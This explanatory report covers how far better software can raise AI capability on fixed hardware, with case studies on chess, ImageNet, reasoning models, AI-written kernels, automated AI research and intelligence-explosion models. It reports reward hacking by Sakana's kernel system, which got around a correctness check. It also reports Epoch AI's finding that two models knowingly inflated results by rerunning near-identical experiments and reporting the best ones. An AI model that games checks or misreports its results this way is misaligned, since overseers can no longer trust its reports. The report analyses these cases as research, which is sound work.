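In chess, researchers can directly test how much stronger better software makes old hardware by running a modern program at the speed of an old computer. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong contributor who posts as hippke asked how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with better software.

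The test used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs. In 10,000 simulated matches, hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine, then matched its strength at each limit to the speed of old processors. Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994. The estimated reserve, the factor by which better software could multiply the hardware's effective compute, was 100 to 1,000.

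A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used Stockfish's measured speed on old computers instead of general processor ratings. This moved the estimated date when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994 to about 1997. Ordinary PCs running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have got them there about nine years earlier.

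The date is uncertain by a few years. The follow-up's measurements imply that a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 140,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, the test's average time per move. That was already enough to match Kasparov. hippke says the figures for hardware from before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. Rewriting Stockfish to suit the old processors might also have made it a few times faster.

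The reserve was smaller on very slow computers, because even an excellent program plays badly with very little computing. Cutting the number of positions Stockfish searched per move 128-fold, from 17.5 million to about 137,000, lowered its rating by 325 points. Cutting it another 32-fold lowered the rating by a further 1,074 points.

Leela Chess Zero, a program that uses a neural network, performed less well on old hardware than Stockfish did. It needed about twice as much computing to reach a rating of 3,000, and a large network might not run on an old machine. The untapped potential of old hardware may therefore depend on the kind of program.

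### How programmers used up the reserve

Programmers found these improvements gradually. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, so they may have taken up to 19 years to discover how well a 1997 PC could play. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. A strong new chess program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead that year, but the organisation that compiled the ratings also began using faster computers. The average program on its list gained 120 points, so hardware probably explains much of the jump.

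*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Affordable processors became eight times faster over the same period. Giving the old version that extra speed closed 30–50% of the gap in ratings, so software accounts for the other 50–70%. The games were short, and the split might differ in longer ones.

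A comparison across a longer period failed because the gap was too large to measure from match results. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish.

### Image recognition in 2012

ImageNet, an annual picture-labelling contest, began in 2010. In its first two years, every entrant mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled only 16.4%, while every other entrant still mislabelled more than 25%.

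AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate if the error rate had been changing linearly, four years if its logarithm had, and six if its reciprocal had. Two years of earlier results are too few to tell which is right.

Only one or two entrants in the ImageNet competition used deep learning in 2012, but almost everyone did a year later, according to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*. Error rates kept falling after the switch, and by 2015 the best was 4.5%, slightly better than the human benchmark in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

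It is unclear how much of the 2012 step was software. Researchers had developed LeNet, a well-known early network of the same type, by 1998. AlexNet's creators trained a much larger network on two graphics chips, using over a million labelled pictures. The step therefore combined an old idea with improvements to it, more computing and more data. As with the first transatlantic flight, a technology had been improving for years before it was good enough to beat the established one.

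### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score, o1-mini scored 136.6. The previous best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0 twelve weeks earlier, in June.

The number of years this represents depends on the earlier trend:

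| Earlier trend | Points per year | Progress (years) | Jump after subtracting 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 10 months |
| Record scores before o1-mini only | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2 years |

The lower rate follows AI Impacts' rule of using only earlier data. It starts from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of other models in March 2023 that progress over the next year looks slow. o1-mini's score is also uncertain. At the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% range for it, the jump on the first line of the table shrinks to about three months.

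Ho and Berg's estimate of a tenfold gain in training compute comes from a separate method, described in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute as it used. A similar comparison of two Anthropic models gave multiples between 1 and 100, centred on about 10.

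Training these models to reason probably added less than 20% to their training compute, so hardware explains little of the gain from training. But reasoning models also use much more compute to answer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg found that the new training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about three.

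The gain also varied between tasks. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were much better at mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training, but hardly better at guessing where someone had taken a photograph.

Competitors caught up within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored higher than o1-mini. OpenAI's full o1 model, released in December 2024, led the index for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the median lead since then has been about seven weeks.

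### A jump followed by faster progress

Reasoning models also sped up progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability. For three of the measures, the best fit was a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

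This pattern is common in other technologies. In 14 of the 15 trends where Grace saw a sharp change in the rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a jump, although she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The faster growth after a jump may matter more than the jump itself. An extra eight points a year would match o1-mini's 6.6-point step in about ten months.

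Increased compute also contributed to the faster growth. Epoch AI estimates in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. That pace could not last long, because reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs.

The timing is not entirely clear either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Companies began using more reinforcement learning and inference compute at around the same time, so reasoning models may not account for all of the acceleration.

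### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), the new model scored well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic calculated the scores with Epoch AI's method but included internal benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's scores.

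The headline figure depends on where the trend line bends. If it bends at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. Two months at that speed equal 8.6 months of earlier progress. If it bends one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth is only 1.9 times as fast. The post's author also read the scores off Anthropic's graph and got a rise of about 8 points, equal to six months of earlier progress. Subtracting the two months that passed from the 8.6-month and six-month estimates gives a jump of about four to seven months.

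More training compute is one possible explanation. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic trained the model with about 10²⁷ FLOP, and leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. That amount would roughly match the industry's long-term trend, but it could have been an unusually large increase for Anthropic.

Better methods could also explain the jump. Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and called the details too sensitive to publish. This suggests that its researchers had found at least one important improvement, but it does not show how much of the gain came from that and how much from a larger training run.

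The measurement may also have overstated Mythos Preview's ability. Anthropic might tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert the results to Epoch AI's public scale and found a smaller jump, though at least one of the converted scores appears to be wrong. Inflated scores alone would not explain why Mythos Preview stood out from Anthropic's earlier models, which were evaluated on the same tests.

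Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back on the old trend. That is consistent with Mythos Preview's lead coming from its size, because a general improvement in method should help a smaller model too. But such an improvement might have come too late to be used in Opus 4.7. The public evidence is not enough to estimate how much of the jump came from software.

### Later scores

No comparable jump has appeared on Epoch AI's public index since then. The index does not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April 2026, 1.6 points above the trend line, or about six weeks ahead of it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, within a point of the line, and no model had beaten that score by mid-August.

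Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The trend line based on earlier reasoning models reaches 166 in late September 2026. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

Another measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it rose from about 12 hours to 87 with Mythos Preview, but the paper calculates this from Anthropic's index scores, so the figure is not independent evidence of a jump.

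### Large gaps and small steps

Hardware can often do much more than existing software gets from it. Whenever better software makes an old computer more capable, the computer must have had unused potential. Chess programmers found a 32-fold gain in eight years, even though they had already been improving their programs for decades.

Single changes have rarely closed such gaps. Even in AI Impacts' sample of trends that looked likely to contain jumps, large robust jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average, and the rest came from smaller improvements or less clear-cut jumps.

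Dario Amodei describes AI research similarly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes him as saying that leading companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. If efficiency triples each year, these improvements are worth about two months, eight months and two years of progress, respectively. Six of the smallest would sustain that rate for a year if their gains multiplied.

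## How well can AI systems make AI software faster?

AI systems can already speed up specialist-tuned kernels by roughly 20–30% in the best-documented cases, and they achieve larger speedups on code that nobody has tuned. They have been much less successful at inventing new training methods. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the best model achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method.

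Making code faster is well suited to automation because a computer can check the result. To test a new kernel, a program runs it on sample inputs, compares its outputs with the old kernel's and times both. This can take seconds and needs no human judgement, so an AI system can succeed even if most of its attempts fail. If only one in every thousand variants it writes is both correct and faster, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one after 5,000 variants.

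Many compilers already do something similar when they time several tile sizes and keep the fastest. A language model can search more widely because it can rewrite the code itself.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). An engineer gives it instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that tests and scores any new version. The system then repeats four steps:

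1. It picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes. The fast Gemini Flash tries many ideas, and the more capable Gemini Pro contributes fewer but better ones.
3. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database.

If the system kept only the top scorers, near-copies of one early success might soon fill the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One keeps several populations of programs that evolve separately. The other keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. An unusual program can then survive long enough to lead to a better program.

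### From one kernel to a whole company

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so removing it entirely would have saved only about 5%. Google had still chosen a significant target. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact.

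A 1% saving would still have cut 16 hours from Meta's 67-day training run for Llama 3 405B, worth about $800,000 at $3 an hour per chip. But if software efficiency triples each year, a 1% gain equals only about three days of progress, and a company would need around 110 such gains to keep up that rate for a year. After about 70 of them, a run like Meta's would be twice as fast and close to the practical limit of its chips.

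AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so matching jobs to machines better leaves less capacity unused. According to Google DeepMind, the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. This gain is small, but it applies to the whole fleet, so it doesn't shrink as the kernel's did.

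AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, the largest gain Google DeepMind reported for a single AI kernel. With that speed-up, a program that spends a fifth of its time on attention would run about 5% faster. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. Using 2% fewer multiplications doesn't necessarily make the calculation faster.

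The engineering time saved may matter more than any of these gains. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cuts the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks to days. If an AI system had done the 19 days of work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for AMD's MI355X in two days, the software would have reached the same speed 17 days sooner.

### Kernel-writing benchmarks

Researchers at Stanford University released KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, in 2025. In each task, a model receives a working PyTorch program, ranging from a single operation to a whole network, and must write faster code that does the same job. With one attempt per task, the best models of early 2025 wrote code that was both correct and faster than the original in less than 20% of tasks.

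Models have become much better since then, and some newer benchmarks compare their code with stronger baselines. Kumar and Hose (2026), in *DataKernelBench*, asked ten models to speed up a standard set of database queries on an H100. The models could run their code and fix errors. The best setup produced code that passed every correctness test and ran 2.11 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler. The faster programs often fused several operations into one kernel or changed the order of the work. Information about the queries helped the models more than information about the chip.

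These results may not carry over to the main kernels of a neural network. Database queries move data irregularly, and engineers have put far less work into tuning them for AI chips than into tuning matrix multiplication. The 2.11-fold gain therefore partly reflects how much room for improvement the compiler had left.

AI companies run their own tests of a model's AI research skills before they release it, but strong models can soon score near the maximum, where the tests no longer measure how much better one model is than the next. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a comment that an Anthropic system card, the safety document published with a model, described all of the company's tests of this kind as close to saturation.

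### Speed-ups that came from the test

A system that tries thousands of variants will also find mistakes in the evaluator. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels for Nvidia chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside programmers who reran the code found that some of the gains were false. One kernel with a reported speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the original.

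The test ran the correct program first, and that program's answer was apparently still in the memory set aside for the new kernel's output. The kernel could therefore skip most of the work and still pass. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness check.

Other loopholes are easy to create by accident. Rounding differs slightly between kernels, so a test has to accept answers that are close enough. If all the correct answers to a task are near zero, a kernel that returns only zeros may pass. If the test always uses the same inputs, a kernel can store the answers in advance. Testers can close these loopholes by using fresh inputs of varied sizes and clearing the memory between runs, but they have to think of each one first.

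A weak baseline can inflate a result even when the new code is correct. PyTorch's compiler alone makes inference 2.3 times faster on average, so an AI-written program that is twice as fast as the uncompiled version would be about 13% slower than the original with the compiler turned on. The 23% speedup of the Gemini kernel is more impressive than many larger figures because the kernel was already in use at a company with strong reasons to tune it.

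### AI-written code in production

In the largest public example from 2026, kernels written by GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20%. That is far more than AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training, but OpenAI did not say how much came from the kernels alone. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers also use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug and optimise their training systems.

Google has extended AlphaEvolve to more of its own systems and to outside customers. According to daily.dev's summary of a later Google DeepMind post, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models, and the software company Schrödinger trained models of the forces between atoms four times faster. These gains are much larger than the one on Gemini, probably because few companies can afford kernel specialists like Google's, so the customers' code was further from the hardware's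 limits. If so, AI systems that write fast code will help smaller developers more than the leading ones, but whether a gain causes a jump in capability depends on the leading developers' best models.

Even with these uses, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Inventing a training method

A new training method takes much longer to test than a kernel. With 3,000 chip-hours, a system could run 180,000 one-minute kernel tests, but only 100 training experiments of 30 chip-hours each. A system with so few attempts needs good ideas to start with.

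Epoch AI gave this budget to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and each tried to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

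GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by rerunning almost identical experiments and reporting the best ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that the models knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such a system would need people to check every claimed improvement, which would take up some of the time saved.

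GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

The Epoch AI test covers a single task, and a model might do better on another. Epoch AI also says that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. AI systems have done well on training tasks that have a fixed target and allow many attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which automated agents from the company Prime Intellect beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun. The harder part of the Epoch AI test was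 finding a new method with a limited number of experiments.

### Research without a score

Many research questions have no single number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference.

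The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then tested them on datasets too small or artificial to settle the question. Within ten hours it dropped its most ambitious goals in both projects, and it never fundamentally changed course after that. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

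The agent found many of the problems through its own checks. It asked other AI systems dozens of times to review its drafts, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. It mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A kernel-writing system can use a failed test directly to improve its next attempt, but an agent that gets a bad review still has to work out which experiment to run instead.

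The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Neither paper was about saving compute, so the study is only indirect evidence about how well AI could find more efficient algorithms.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An AI system that can't run a research project alone can still make researchers faster. The best public evidence on the size of this effect is METR's November 2026 assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

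METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic also supplied data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for internal models, according to METR as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

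The public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and the result depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
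| One-off jump with Claude Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.6 after the jump |

The first three rows come from METR. The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR found that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. The figure for all developers might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

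The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong comment that redraws METR's graph. A larger class of model could explain the jump, and researchers' use of that model could explain some of the faster progress that followed. METR's data on newer, unreleased models makes it less likely that there was only a jump, because those models continued the faster trend.

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means progress without AI help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest.

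AI seems to help mostly with engineering. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. That fits the results of Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did better at engineering than at research.

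Employees' own impressions are a poor measure of the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

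Anthropic's public statements were also incomplete. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

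### Did METR measure compute efficiency?

METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not let it publish them. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also removed intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. The public figure therefore measures how fast benchmark scores rose, and outsiders can't tell how much less compute Anthropic now needs for a given ability.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the doubling would require software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Training compute did not grow faster, so software must account for all the extra progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

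A round-number example gives a similar answer. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with software contributing a factor of 3 and training compute a factor of 3.3. Doubling the pace means growing tenfold every six months, or 100-fold a year. If training compute still grows 3.3-fold, software has to supply the remaining factor of 30, and

log 30 ÷ log 3 = 3.1

so software efficiency would be growing at about three times its earlier pace.

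This conversion assumes that scores on Anthropic's index rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic raised its scores by training more heavily on tasks like those in the benchmarks, the true efficiency gain would be smaller. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.5 a year for software, or 1.8 times the earlier pace.

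## Can software progress feed on itself while hardware stays fixed?

Software progress might feed on itself while hardware stays fixed, but most published estimates of the feedback are too close to the break-even point to show whether progress would keep accelerating or fade. When AI systems do the research, better software lets a company run more of them, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those systems then improve the software further. Researchers call a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

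Faster progress alone doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but AI companies have also been adding both.

### Returns to research

If the returns to research are r, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore rises fourfold if r is 2 and 1.4-fold if r is 0.5.

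Suppose AI does all the research, and the work it gets through each month is proportional to software efficiency. To double efficiency, total effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

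| r | Time relative to previous doubling | Next three doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24, 48, 96 |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so a realistic model also needs a limit on how good software can get.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli uses growth of about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for staff, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In earlier work listed by Tadepalli, Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

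Any error in the estimated rate of software progress causes a proportional error in r. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that some estimates assume efficiency grows threefold a year, while his own best guess is tenfold. If growth in research effort stays the same, using tenfold instead of threefold multiplies r by log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1.

Running more copies of an AI may also be a poor substitute for running a better one, since a crowd of first-year students can't necessarily do the work of one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans delay the rest, while improving capability alone means the same chips have to cover more tasks and can do less on each.

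Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability from METR's time horizon and gets 3.45, above the threshold of 1. The returns for capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the returns for efficiency were lower in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

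### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates progress after AI takes over all research at an AI company. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Research effort rises 900-fold, while the number of chips stays the same.

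The initial speed-up in software progress is much smaller, between 2 and 32 times with a median of 8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and their experiments still need chips. In a simple version of the model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined speed-up of 15 times. A survey of five AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, since earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

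For r they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which they reach in several steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher abler | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent methods for | 1.7 |
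| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several steps rest on judgement, and some are large enough to change the conclusion. For example, without the doubling to account for more capable AI researchers, the result would be about 0.6, well below the threshold.

### How much better could software get?

Forethought estimates that the limit on software efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI research. The estimate starts from the human brain, which performs very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI system able to replace researchers takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, matching human learning would improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought widens the range for this gain to between two and six orders of magnitude.

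Human learning is probably far from the limit too. Davidson and Houlden guess how much each of its shortcomings costs:

| Shortcoming of human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Too little data for the brain's size | 10–100,000 |
| Much of the data irrelevant to AI research | 3–10 |
| Poor quality of the relevant data | 3–300 |
| Physical constraints on the brain | 3–100 |
| Useful genetic differences spread across many people | 3–10 |
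| Learning method left by evolution | 3–30 |
| Slow communication through language | 3–10 |

Multiplying these gains together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The paper lowers the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

The upper end is especially speculative because its largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, and nobody knows whether brains follow that rule. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found was about 100-fold in three years, for GPT-2.

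In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after less than two orders of magnitude, then continues at a slowing pace.

### Years of progress in one

The simulation gives these chances, assuming that a company has already automated its research:

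| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and hardware the other half. With hardware fixed, three years of overall progress would therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

The feedback loop contributes less to these results than the name "intelligence explosion" suggests. A constant sixfold speed-up would also produce six years of software progress in one year. Under the paper's assumptions, the initial speed-up exceeds 6 in 60% of cases and 20 in 17%, almost the same as the simulated chances of fitting that many years of progress into one year (57% and 18%). The cases that accelerate and those that slow down apparently almost cancel out over the first year.

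Two variants test the simplifications. In one, the company uses part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so retraining can keep up with the research. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI takes over the research gradually during five years of growth in computing. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though this variant also assumes a higher r and a more distant limit.

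### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and fixed hardware limits how many tests they can run. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. With equal weight on both inputs,

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing for experiments and L is research effort, both set to 1 at today's level. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. It is 1 if they are interchangeable, and negative if each is essential.

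Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches ½^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, that is

0.5^(−2.5) = 5.7

so even unlimited research effort would speed up progress less than sixfold. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the research effort | Pace with unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
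| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| 0 | 30 | no ceiling |

The middle column makes no deduction for duplicated work. Forethought's simulation uses ρ = 0, so it has no hard ceiling of this kind.

Epoch AI took the value −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and argues that AI research is less constrained than a factory. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, not 900-fold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production to use whatever they have in abundance, which fast AI researchers might do within weeks.

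Davidson also points out that experiments are the scarce input, and that efficiency gains reduce the computing each one needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. K in the formula then rises along with L, and the ceiling rises too.

More efficient algorithms help less if the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. A company usually uses better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same computing power, so the number of such experiments it can run stays fixed. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require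 huge experiments, but weaker evidence about methods that show their value only at large scale.

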